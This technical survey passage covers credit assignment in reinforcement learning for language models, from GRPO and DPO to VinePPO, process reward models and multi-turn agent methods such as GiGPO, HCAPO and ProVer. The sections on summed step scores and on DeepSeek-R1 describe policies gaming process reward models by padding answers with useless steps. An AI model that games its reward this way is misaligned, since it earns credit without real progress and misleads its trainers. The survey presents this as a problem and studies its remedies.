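The first two columns differ only by a factor of 7/8, which a slightly different learning rate would cancel, so including an answer's own reward in the average is harmless. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect because the divisor differs from question to question.

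Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out exactly what the division does. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the GRPO update for that question, before clipping and penalties, is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here $\bar s_+$ is the average, over the correct answers, of the weight change that would make each answer more likely, and $\bar s_-$ is the same average over the wrong answers.

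This formula helps explain why uniform credit works as well as it does. If all eight answers open with the same sentence, that sentence contributes equally to both averages and cancels out. Only the differences between right and wrong answers remain. Some of those differences are accidental, such as a correct answer using "therefore" more often, and these average out only over many groups.

Without the division, the multiplier would be $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. A group with one correct answer out of eight would then count 44% as much as an evenly split group, compared with 66% under GRPO. The division therefore gives more weight to very hard and very easy questions. Zichen Liu and colleagues criticised this as a bias in 2025 and removed the division in a version called Dr. GRPO. Using the success rates recorded for 215,608 problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that the division raises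 the most extreme problems' share of the update from 13.9% to 24.7%. The division is not obviously a mistake, since in their simulation GRPO improved on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

GRPO also averages over the tokens in each answer before it averages over answers. It therefore penalizes each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer only a tenth as much as each token in a wrong 100-token answer, which favors long wrong answers over short ones. Dr. GRPO removes this effect too.

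### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight answers get the same reward, such as 0 when all are wrong or 1 when all are right, each reward minus the average is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so GRPO's formula becomes 0/0. Programs avoid this by adding a tiny number to the divisor or by skipping the group, but either way the model learns nothing from the group. It also learns nothing from such a group with RLOO.

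If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is unanimous (all right or all wrong) with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight answers, that is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, but 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. With 64 answers, the 66% drops to 4%. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on the large problem set.

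DAPO, another 2025 variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more questions to replace them. In *Lecture 5* of his course on post-training, Lambert lists several teams that also test problems beforehand and keep those the model solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time. This saves computing time, but it removes the problems the model cannot yet solve. Some of the wrong answers to those problems may be nearly right, but scoring only the final answer does not reveal which.

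### Token values inside DPO

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model or any RL. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces the reward model's score for an answer with a quantity calculated from the policy. Because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, this quantity splits into one term per token:

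$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose people prefer "It is Canberra." to "It is Sydney.", and $\beta$ is 0.1. If training raises the probability of "Canberra" from 10% to 74%, that token scores $0.1 \times \ln 7.4 = 0.20$. If the probability of "Sydney" falls from 60% to 15%, it scores −0.14. The words "It is" appear in both answers after the same prompt, so their scores cancel. The difference in score comes entirely from the words that differ, even though nobody labelled any tokens.

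Rafailov and other colleagues argued in 2024 that these scores are more than a by-product. Consider the policy $\pi^*$ that gets the best possible reward after subtracting the KL penalty. As Zhang restates their result, this policy satisfies

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where the values count both future rewards and future penalties. The right-hand side is an advantage. A perfectly trained DPO model would therefore contain a correct advantage for every token, and anyone could read it off by comparing two probabilities.

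Many different token rewards fit the same comparisons of whole answers, and DPO learns those that equal each token's advantage under the best policy. This equality holds only at the optimum. During training, DPO strengthens all tokens of the preferred answer equally and weakens all tokens of the other equally, so it has to learn which tokens matter from many overlapping pairs, as Christiano's reward model did.

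Rafailov and colleagues inserted errors into a summary of a Reddit post about a job interview. The DPO model gave the altered words low scores, and the scores of the other words barely changed. The result is encouraging, but a factual error in a short summary is much easier to locate than the decisive step in a long proof.

### A value network that could not rank steps

Uniform credit may succeed only because value networks are poor. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested this by measuring how well PPO's value network judged steps in mathematical solutions. They trained RhoMath (1.1 billion weights) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion) each on GSM8K and MATH. Each model learned first from worked solutions, then through RL with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

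To estimate the true value of a partly written solution, the researchers had the model finish it 256 times and counted how often the answer was right. They then took five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the value network gave the best one the highest value. On MATH with the larger model, it did so about 20% of the time for most of training, roughly the rate expected from guessing, and improved only slightly.

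The network's predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, a good result by a standard measure. But a network can achieve this by recognising how hard each problem is, which doesn't help it choose between two steps in the same problem. The network's errors also grew as a solution went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorised familiar openings and performed badly on the more varied text that followed.

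Their replacement, VinePPO, gets its values by sampling. A program can feed a partial solution back into the model and ask for a new ending, which is the kind of reset that a perfect backgammon simulator allows. VinePPO samples $K$ endings from the start of each step, usually nine, and averages their rewards to get $\hat V$. The advantage of a step is then

$$\hat A(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

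and every token in the step gets it. The extra endings serve only to estimate values, and the policy does not train on them.

Take a correct four-step solution to a problem that the model usually gets wrong:

| Step | Correct endings before it | Correct endings after it | VinePPO advantage | Uniform credit, baseline 3/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defines the unknowns | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 0 | 0.67 |
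| Finds a useful substitution | 3 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Expands the brackets | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 0 | 0.67 |
| States the answer | 8 of 9 | Finished, reward 1 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

The substitution gets most of the credit. Zhang's survey gives a different formula, the final reward minus the value before the step, which would give the first step 0.67 as well.

These estimates are noisy: when half of all endings succeed, the average of nine endings is typically off by about 0.17, so a single advantage can easily have the wrong sign. But the estimates are unbiased, so their errors average out over more training, unlike those of a value network that systematically scores the wrong step higher.

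All methods trained on 64 answers per question, not counting VinePPO's extra endings. The table shows how often the model's first answer to a test problem was correct:

| Method | RhoMath, GSM8K | RhoMath, MATH | DeepSeekMath, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 40.3% | 15.5% | 69.6% | 32.8% |
| RLOO | 44.5% | 17.3% | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| GRPO | 44.6% | 17.8% | 74.8% | 36.4% |
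| A variant of DPO | 46.4% | 19.2% | 74.4% | 37.6% |
| PPO | 50.1% | 18.1% | 78.9% | 42.8% |
| VinePPO | 53.4% | 23.0% | 80.1% | 46.0% |

VinePPO and PPO differed only in how they estimated values, so the gap in their results is good evidence that better credit assignment helps. RhoMath's accuracy on MATH also rose as VinePPO sampled more completions from each state, from 19.9% with one to 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine.

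Each round of VinePPO took up to five times as long as a round of PPO on the smaller model, RhoMath, and up to twice as long on the larger one, DeepSeekMath. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner because it needed fewer updates. With RhoMath, it needed about a ninth as many updates and took a third of the time; with DeepSeekMath, it needed about a third as many and took two-thirds of the time.

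PPO beat GRPO and RLOO in all four tests, even though its value network could barely rank steps. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, however, it lost to both forms of uniform credit. Tuning probably explains part of the discrepancy. Kazemnejad and colleagues searched extensively for good PPO settings, then started GRPO and RLOO from those settings and adjusted them. Also, even a value network that is bad at comparing alternative steps may detect when a solution has gone badly wrong.

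### The price of sampling

VinePPO takes a lot of computation when solutions are long. An ending sampled from a random point is on average half as long as the full solution. With nine endings per step, the extra text for one training answer equals about 45 full solutions when there are ten steps and about 450 when there are 100. Zhang's survey puts competition problems at 20 to 100 steps and 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more, far longer than the short solutions on which VinePPO did well.

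*TreeRPO* (2025) reduces this waste by growing a tree of solutions. It estimates a step's value from the branches that grow out of it and compares each step with its siblings, the way GRPO compares whole answers. It reports 2.9% better performance than GRPO. SPO, which Zhang also describes, samples endings only where the reasoning turns to a new subproblem.

Feeding the text back into the model may not restore its exact internal state. Zhang cites 2026 work by Matteson showing that this difference adds noise to estimates of a token's credit, and recommends repeating identical branches to measure the noise.

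### Labels for each step

VinePPO measures each step's value from scratch. A *process reward model* (PRM) instead learns to score steps from labelled examples, and can then score new steps with little compute.

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared process and outcome feedback on GSM8K in 2022. Rewarding only final answers led to about as many correct answers as using step labels, and required less labelling. But a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and reducing such cases required either step labels or a reward model that approximated those labels. Their best methods lowered the error rate on final answers from a previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of correct answers reached by faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

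In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to MATH problems. Each label marked a step as good, bad or neutral. Their PRM predicted the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution, so one doubtful step could sink it. They then had a language model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and used different methods to select one:

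| Way of selecting a solution | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The most common final answer | 69.6% |
| A reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% |
| The PRM | 78.2% |

The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data. Neither experiment used the PRM as a reward for RL. Choosing among finished solutions is an easier test, because the model that writes them does not learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes.

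Human labels are expensive, so Peiyi Wang and colleagues generated labels automatically in *Math-Shepherd*. For each step in a solution, a model wrote several endings. The step's label was either the fraction of endings that reached the right answer, or 1 if any did and 0 otherwise. If three of eight endings succeed, the label is 0.375 by the first rule and 1 by the second. VinePPO's $\hat V$ is the same fraction, but Math-Shepherd trains a PRM to predict it, so it doesn't have to generate endings during RL. Rewarding each step with this PRM raised a 7-billion-weight Mistral model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with only an outcome reward model reached 81.8% and 31.3%.

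### How summed step scores go wrong

A Math-Shepherd score estimates how likely the model is to succeed from a given point, which makes it a value and not an advantage. When RL adds these scores up, the model can earn reward for steps that make no progress. Suppose it has almost finished an easy problem and has a 90% chance of getting it right. If it writes "Let me check that again", its chance is still about 90%, so the PRM scores the useless step 0.9, and ten such steps add 9 points to the total.

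Compare a short correct solution with a padded wrong one:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Padded, with one serious error | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

Shao and colleagues describe a process version of GRPO that normalizes each step's score by subtracting the average over all steps in the group and dividing by the standard deviation. It then credits each token with the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards. Subtracting the average removes some of the reward for padding, but a step that scores above average still earns credit each time the model repeats it.

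A 2025 method called PURE instead defines the value of a point in a solution as the lowest score of any later step. Zhang explains that high scores on other steps can then no longer make up for an error. In PURE's experiments, training on summed scores collapsed almost at once, while training on the minimum score matched training on checked final answers in 30% as many training steps. The model still sometimes exploited the PRM. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems reduced this and produced the best model, which averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks.

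Another remedy is to reward each step by the *change* in the predicted chance of success, as RUDDER does, so that a step like "Let me check that again" gets about 0. VinePPO does this with values estimated from sampled completions. This would not fully prevent a model from exploiting a PRM, because the model could still gain reward from steps that raise the PRM's prediction without raising the actual chance of success.

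The minimum rule has its own problem in long solutions. Reasoning models often try an approach that fails and then backtrack. If the PRM scores the failed attempt 0.2, every step up to that point gets a value of at most 0.2, even when the final answer is right and the attempt revealed what was wrong.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 went without process rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) while developing R1 and abandoned them. Its 2025 report gave three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, intermediate steps are hard to check, since automatic labels may be poor and people cannot label enough steps. Third, the policy learns to exploit a PRM used in training, so the developer must keep retraining the PRM. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for choosing among finished answers, but judged their benefit in large-scale RL small relative to the extra computation.

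Sampling methods partly address the first two objections. VinePPO can split a solution at any convenient point and estimate how often the model succeeds from there, without needing to determine whether each step is correct. This works for problems whose answers a program can check, but many questions have no such answer.

PRIME, also from 2025, scores each token instead of dividing a solution into steps. It trains a reward model only on whether final answers are right, then computes the token scores with the same probability ratio as DPO. Because it needs no other labels, it can keep updating the reward model on the policy's newest answers, which addresses the third objection. PRIME's developers reported that it reached the same training reward as RLOO in 40% as many training steps and finished with a reward 6.9% higher.

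Another way to get a signal for every token is to learn from a better model. Lambert describes how Xiaomi used this method to train MiMo-V2-Flash in 2025. Xiaomi first trained a specialist model for each area, such as maths or code. It then trained a single student model on the student's own answers, using the specialists as teachers to provide a reward for each token. The student matched its strongest teacher in every area. This method divides credit well among tokens, but it still requires training the teachers.

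None of this shows that DeepSeek was wrong. PURE and PRIME reported their main results with models of 7 billion weights, while R1 has 671 billion, and DeepSeek did not publish the experiments behind its decision. DeepSeek also objected to the amount of computation required, so a method that learns in fewer training steps refutes that objection only if each step still takes little enough computation.

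### Bringing back the value network

A value network takes much less compute per answer than sampling endings, so several teams tried to make value networks work better on long solutions. One problem was the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95, which makes the credit for early tokens in a long answer depend on the value network's predictions.

Initializing a value network from a reward model, as InstructGPT did, can also badly bias its predictions for the opening of a long solution, because the reward model has learned to score only complete answers.

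ByteDance's VAPO, published in April 2025, addressed both problems. It first held the policy fixed and trained the value network to predict the actual outcomes of its answers. During RL, the value network continued to learn with $\lambda = 1$, so its targets were free of bootstrapping. The policy used a $\lambda$ that depended on the answer's length $l$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

For an answer of 200 tokens, $\lambda$ is 0.9, and for one of 10,000 tokens it is 0.998. In the longer answer, a token 1,000 places from the end still receives about 14% of the last token's TD error, whereas it would receive practically none if $\lambda$ were 0.95.

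ByteDance compared results on AIME 2024, all starting from the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model:

| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| DeepSeek's run with uniform credit | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without training the value network first | 11 |
| VAPO with the same $\lambda$ for policy and value network | 33 |
| VAPO with a fixed $\lambda$ for the policy | 45 |

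Using a value network was therefore better than using none if it was well prepared, but much worse if it was badly prepared. The size of the advantage is less certain. VAPO also included an extra term that trained the model to imitate its own correct answers, and without that term it scored 54. That is four points above DAPO, or about one of the competition's 30 problems.

A simpler remedy, ordinary PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no KL penalty, also worked. Lambert notes that Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project from February 2025, used this setup. With $\lambda = 1$, the value network acts only as a baseline, so its errors add noise without biasing the average update. If the network predicts a 30% chance of success early in a correct solution and 90% near the end, the early tokens get an advantage of 0.7 and the late ones 0.1.

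In 2026, some researchers tried to assign credit to individual steps without a value network. Zhang describes two such methods, InT and PRL. In InT, the model proposes a change to one of its own steps and tests whether the result changes. PRL extends the link between probabilities and advantages from tokens to steps. InT comes closer to measuring what a step caused, while PRL's guarantee, like DPO's, applies to an optimal policy.

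### When uniform credit is enough

One score for a whole answer can work even when the answer is long. Zhang puts R1's average solution to AIME 2025 at about 23,000 tokens, so DeepSeek's approach handles answers hundreds of times longer than Ahmadian and colleagues' summaries. Uniform credit works there because the trainer can generate many answers to the same problem and check them automatically, so irrelevant differences average out. More answers can make up for cruder credit, and relying on them is often a good choice when answers take little compute to generate. VinePPO's results suggest that it isn't always the best choice, even for short solutions.

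The trade-off gets worse on problems that the model almost never solves. If one answer in 200 is correct, 96% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and neither GRPO nor RLOO can learn from those groups. Sampling endings helps only if some wrong answers pass through a point from which success is more likely. A good PRM could reward progress even when every ending fails, but automatic labels are least informative on such problems.

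Uniform credit is also a poor choice when the reasoning matters as well as the answer, because it strengthens every step of a correct solution, including a mistake that a later mistake cancelled. That may be acceptable for a calculator, but a student who reads the solution will learn the mistake. Training an agent that spends hours using tools is difficult for a different reason. The trainer can collect only a few complete runs and often cannot return to the middle of one to try another action.

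## Agents that act for many turns before a result, 2024 to 2026

An agent fixing a bug in a large program may search the code, open a file, edit a line and run the tests, repeating these steps dozens of times. Each message the model writes, including any tool call in it, is a *turn*. After each turn, the tool returns something the model did not write, such as an error message or a web page. The score usually comes only after the last turn, so the trainer has to work out which turns affected the score, as well as which tokens within them did.

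A maths solution contains only the problem and the model's own words, so a trainer can return to almost any point in it by feeding the text back in. An agent's situation includes more than text. The same search may return a useful page today and an error tomorrow, so a good query can look bad by chance. The agent sees what a command printed, but may not see every file the command changed. Restoring the conversation does not undo the agent's edits to a database or recall an email it has sent. Zhang therefore asks researchers to state whether they fed the text back in, resumed the model's exact internal state, or restored a saved copy of the environment.

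### When the log cannot settle the sign

The problem of the agent that follows an unrecorded coin toss also arises with tools. Suppose a website randomly shows one of two page layouts, and the agent always succeeds by clicking the left button on layout 1 and the right button on layout 2. If the log omits the layouts, either of two websites could have produced it:

| | Website A, left | Website A, right | Website B, left | Website B, right |
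|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout 1 | **1** | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| Layout 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | **1** |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent only gets the results in bold, which are the same for both websites, so no one can tell from the log whether always clicking left instead of right would raise the average reward by ½ or lower it by ½.

Restoring each page and trying both buttons shows which button is better on average. Adding the layout to the log would not be enough, because the agent never clicks right on layout 1. On website A, left scores 1 more than right on layout 1 and the same on layout 2, for an average difference of ½. On website B, left scores the same as right on layout 1 and 1 less on layout 2, for an average difference of −½. Zhang proves that such paired comparisons are correct on average if both branches start from the same full state and have the same later policy, time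 limit, grader and sources of chance.

A language model's output depends on the text and images in its context, and partly on chance. A trainer who keeps the whole context therefore has a record of everything except chance that influenced the output. Some of that information is missing when the log leaves out an image, or when a method compares turns using only part of the context. Of 42 papers that Zhang examined in full, 32 proposed ways to address the difficulty of checking intermediate steps, and only 10 proposed ways to address partial observability.

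### Values for turns and for tokens

A value network can assign credit during a long run without restoring earlier states. In early 2024, Yifei Zhou and colleagues published ArCHer, which learns the value of whole messages. A message that leads to a more promising situation gets credit when the reply arrives, before the task ends. ArCHer uses this credit to train the policy that picks the message's individual tokens.

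Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train a value network with two outputs. One predicts the return before each turn, and the other predicts it before each token. They apply generalized advantage estimation separately to the sequence of turns and the sequence of tokens, then combine the results. Token $j$ of turn $k$ gets

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\Big(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j} - \bar A^{\text{tok}}_k\Big)$$

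where $\bar A^{\text{tok}}_k$ is the average token advantage in that turn. Subtracting the average means that the token part can move credit around within a message but cannot change the message's average.

For tokens, Chen and colleagues set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1, so a token's advantage is the actual return minus the value predicted just before the token. The reward arrives only after the message ends, so every token in the message has the same return. The return cancels out of the bracket, leaving $\bar V_k - V_{k,j}$, the average predicted value in the message minus the value predicted just before this token.

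Suppose a message has four tokens and a turn advantage of 0.3, and the predicted values before the tokens are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The average is 0.5, so with $\alpha = 1$ the tokens get 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The third token raised the prediction but gets the same credit as the two before it. The result of the run affects the turn's advantage, while the variation in credit within the message depends only on the value network's predictions. If those predictions are wrong for half-written messages, a clear success or failure at the end does not correct the division of credit until the network has learned from it.

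Chen and colleagues tested VETTA on four benchmarks, including ALFWorld and WebShop, which are used throughout this research. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, such as heating an egg and putting it on a table. WebShop is a simulated shopping site where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. With a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion weights, VETTA succeeded on 91.9% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, 5.8 and 6.4 percentage points above the best alternative. With 7 billion weights, its lead shrank to 1.2 and 0.8 points. It also had the highest success rates on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments.

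The value network kept only the first two of the starting model's 28 layers. This cut the time spent on the network by 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop, and the agents did better than with all 28 layers.

The main evidence for combining the two levels is a comparison on WebShop. With the value network trained on both turns and tokens, combined credit reached 72.8%, token credit alone 67.4% and turn credit alone 59.8%. Adding the two advantages without subtracting the average gave 55.0%. However, turn credit alone reached 68.0% when the value network was trained only on turns. Chen and colleagues calculated their error bars by testing the same trained model three times, so the bars don't show how much results vary between training runs, and gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

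### Comparing runs that meet

GiGPO, which Lang Feng and colleagues published in 2025, needs no value network. It samples a group of runs on the same task, as GRPO does, and looks for states that occur more than once. It then compares what happened after each action taken from the same state.

Suppose three shopping runs reach the same page of search results. Run 1 opens the right product, chooses a size and buys it. Run 2 goes to the next page of results, comes back, and then does the same as run 1. Run 3 opens the wrong product and fails. With a discount of 0.95 per step, the average return over the four visits to the page is 0.65:

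| Visit | Action | Steps still to come | Discounted return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Opens the right product | 2 | 0.90 | +0.25 |
| Run 2, first visit | Goes to the next page | 4 | 0.81 | +0.16 |
| Run 2, second visit | Opens the right product | 2 | 0.90 | +0.25 |
| Run 3 | Opens the wrong product | Fails | 0 | −0.65 |

GiGPO adds this advantage to the one that GRPO gives the whole run. GRPO alone would credit the detour as much as the purchase, but GiGPO credits the detour less, using information from runs the trainer already has.

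The method needs different runs to reach the same state. Many shopping agents see the same results page, but two programming agents that have edited different files may never be in the same state again. A match can also be misleading if the method compares only the page on the screen. One agent may click "back" because it remembers a better product, and another because it is lost. The comparison omits the agents' memory, which plays the same role as the hidden layout, so the credit for clicking "back" mixes two different situations.

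### Asking the model in hindsight

The hindsight method of 2019 must train a network to estimate how likely each action looks once the outcome is known. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe HCAPO, which uses the language model itself to make this estimate. After a successful run, they add the final state to the prompt and calculate how likely the model would now be to write each action it took. This step generates no new text, and they report that it takes 8.3% of training time.

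The resulting score $h_t$ for an action is an average probability per token. HCAPO then calculates

$$\rho_t = \frac{h_t}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} h_k}$$

limits it to a fixed range, and multiplies it by the discounted reward. After comparing the product with the group's average, it adds the difference to the run's GRPO advantage.

The denominator is a considerable shortcut. The original method divides by the policy's earlier probability of the *same* action, whereas HCAPO divides by the average hindsight score of *all* actions in the run. An invented run in which an agent must find a mug shows the difference:

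| Action | Probability before | Probability in hindsight | Original ratio | HCAPO ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the kitchen | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| Looks behind the microwave and finds the mug | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| Opens an empty drawer | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The original ratio favours the discovery, while HCAPO's favours the walk to the kitchen, which was obvious all along. HCAPO sets negative hindsight corrections to zero in successful runs, so the discovery would keep its share of the run's ordinary credit but could miss the bonus. It is unclear how often this happens, because Tan and colleagues' main results measure the performance of the trained agents, not the accuracy of the ratios.

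*GraphHCA* (2026) avoids the shortcut with Bayes' rule. If an action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, the original ratio equals

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s')}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

If finding the mug raises the chance of success from 25% to 75%, the ratio is 3. Hindsight credit then depends again on estimating values, which takes only one number per state instead of a probability for every sentence the model might write.

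HCAPO did improve on GRPO. With the 7-billion-weight model, success rose from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, where the average run also shortened from about 7.8 steps to 5.8. Whether it improved on GiGPO depends on which version of GiGPO one picks. Feng and colleagues reported one that divides by the standard deviation and one that doesn't. Tan and colleagues compared HCAPO with the former, and Chen and colleagues compared VETTA with the latter:

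| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, with division | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| GiGPO, without division | 86.1% | 67.4% | 90.2% | 75.2% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 68.5% | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| VETTA | 91.9% | 73.8% | 95.5% | 76.0% |

On WebShop, with a model of 7 billion weights, HCAPO scores higher than one version of GiGPO and lower than the other, but both differences are smaller than the reported variation. Adding a smoothing step, which spreads credit to neighbouring actions, raised HCAPO's score on ALFWorld to 96.9%.

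### A judge proposes, new runs decide

VinePPO samples new endings from every step, which takes far too long when each ending involves dozens of tool calls. ProVer, the method introduced in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), samples endings from only two points in a run and uses a second language model to choose them.

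This judge reads one successful run and short previews of the failed runs on the same task. It can search the failed runs for places where they went wrong, then proposes a segment of up to four turns that may explain why the successful run succeeded. ProVer restores the environment to its state just before the segment and has the current policy try to finish the task eight times. It then does the same from just after the segment. As in VinePPO, the estimated advantage, $\hat\Delta$, is the difference between the two success rates.

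Suppose two of the eight original runs succeeded, so a successful run has a GRPO advantage of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. If two of eight new runs started before the segment succeed, and six of eight started after it succeed, $\hat\Delta$ is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. The tokens in the segment then get an advantage of $0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25$, and the rest of the run keeps 0.75. If the difference is zero or negative, ProVer leaves the segment's advantage unchanged. ProVer never uses the judge's opinion as a reward, so a run that the judge rates highly doesn't directly earn more reward for that rating.

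Jung and colleagues compared this with other methods, using the Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights. In SearchQA, the agent searches a collection of documents to answer questions.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.8% | 45.7% | 40.9% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra runs as ProVer | 93.3% | 44.9% | 41.2% | 59.8% |
| GiGPO | 97.0% | 40.9% | 41.8% | 59.9% |
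| Judge's verdicts used directly as credit | 95.3% | 48.1% | 43.5% | 62.3% |
| ProVer with random segments | 94.0% | 42.4% | 42.8% | 59.7% |
| ProVer | 98.3% | 47.9% | 47.0% | 64.4% |

The controls make this comparison more informative than most in the field. Giving GRPO the extra runs did not help, and neither did checking segments picked at random, so the gain depends on choosing the right segments to check. On SearchQA, only 19.5% of random segments had a positive estimate, compared with 62.5% of those the judge proposed. ProVer generated 2% to 17% more text than GRPO, and the judge cost another 4 to 11 cents per training step. A larger judge did not work better. As with VETTA, the error bars come from repeated tests.

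However, ignoring negative estimates makes the credit too high. If a segment made no difference and half of all endings succeeded, it would still get a positive estimate by chance about 40% of the time, and its average bonus would be about 0.1. ProVer also needs an environment it can restore, so it can't be used for an agent working on a live website or a customer's account.

### From a score back to a correction

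During a task, an agent often gets feedback that is more useful than its final score. In Cursor's example, a coding agent calls a tool that does not exist, gets the message "Tool not found", and carries on. Among hundreds of other tool calls, the mistake barely affects the result, so the final reward barely discourages it.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a way to correct a mistake at the turn where it happened. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the trainer inserts a reminder of the available tools just before that turn. With this hint in context, the model gives the nonexistent tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. The model then learns to match these probabilities without the hint, on that turn only. Ordinary RL on the whole run continues at the same time.

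This is called *self-distillation*, because the model acts as its own teacher. It turns an evaluation back into the kind of correction Widrow and Hoff used, with a desired output for each token and an error that backpropagation can use directly. But the desired output comes from the model's own response to a hint, so nobody has to write it.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give the general form. For a question $x$, feedback $f$ and the answer so far $y_{<t}$, the advantage of a possible next token $v$ is

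$$A_t(v) = \ln \frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to write a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to $n$, and it writes a range that ends at `n + 1`. The feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose this feedback lowers the probability of the plus sign from 90% to 10% and raises the probability of a closing bracket in its place from 5% to 85%. The plus sign gets an advantage of $\ln(0.1/0.9) = -2.2$ and the bracket gets $\ln(0.85/0.05) = 2.8$, although the model never wrote the bracket. GRPO would have given every token in the answer the same negative advantage, and the model would have had to find the alternative by trial and error.

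On competitive programming problems, this method raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved GRPO, and it needed only a quarter as many answers to match GRPO's final accuracy. Where the environment returned only a pass or a fail, Hübotter and colleagues used a successful answer from the same group as feedback for the failed ones. This gave an average accuracy of 70.2% on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO scored higher in biology. These tasks need only one answer each, so the results are weak evidence about runs of many turns.

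Cursor applied its version to much longer runs but published no test of the hints' separate effect. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents, but Cursor had also trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous model.

Self-distillation also lacks ProVer's check, a new run that tests whether the change helps. If the hint is wrong or the model misreads it, training makes a mistake more likely. *AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) limits this risk by using the final result to determine whether a run's actions become more or less likely. It uses the teacher's probabilities only to set the size of the change at each turn. The method reached 89.1% on ALFWorld with a 7-billion-weight model.

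When agents search for information, the documents they find can provide feedback even if every run fails. In *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how likely the model is to write the correct answer given the question and the documents found so far. If a new document raises the correct answer's average log-probability per token from −3 to −1, the typical probability of each token rises from 5% to 37%. In the better of their two versions, a search gets credit for the rise from just before it to the end of the run, so it shares the credit for any later discovery it made possible. A search that returns only documents the agent has already seen gets no positive credit.

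Wang and colleagues exclude the agent's own reasoning from this measurement, because otherwise the agent could raise its score by writing down guesses. The method gave a usable signal in more than 97% of the groups in which every run failed. Across seven sets of questions, it improved on GRPO by 1.0 percentage points with a 3-billion-parameter model and by 4.8 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. The method needs a known correct answer, and the agent could still earn credit for a document that mentions the right name for the wrong reason.

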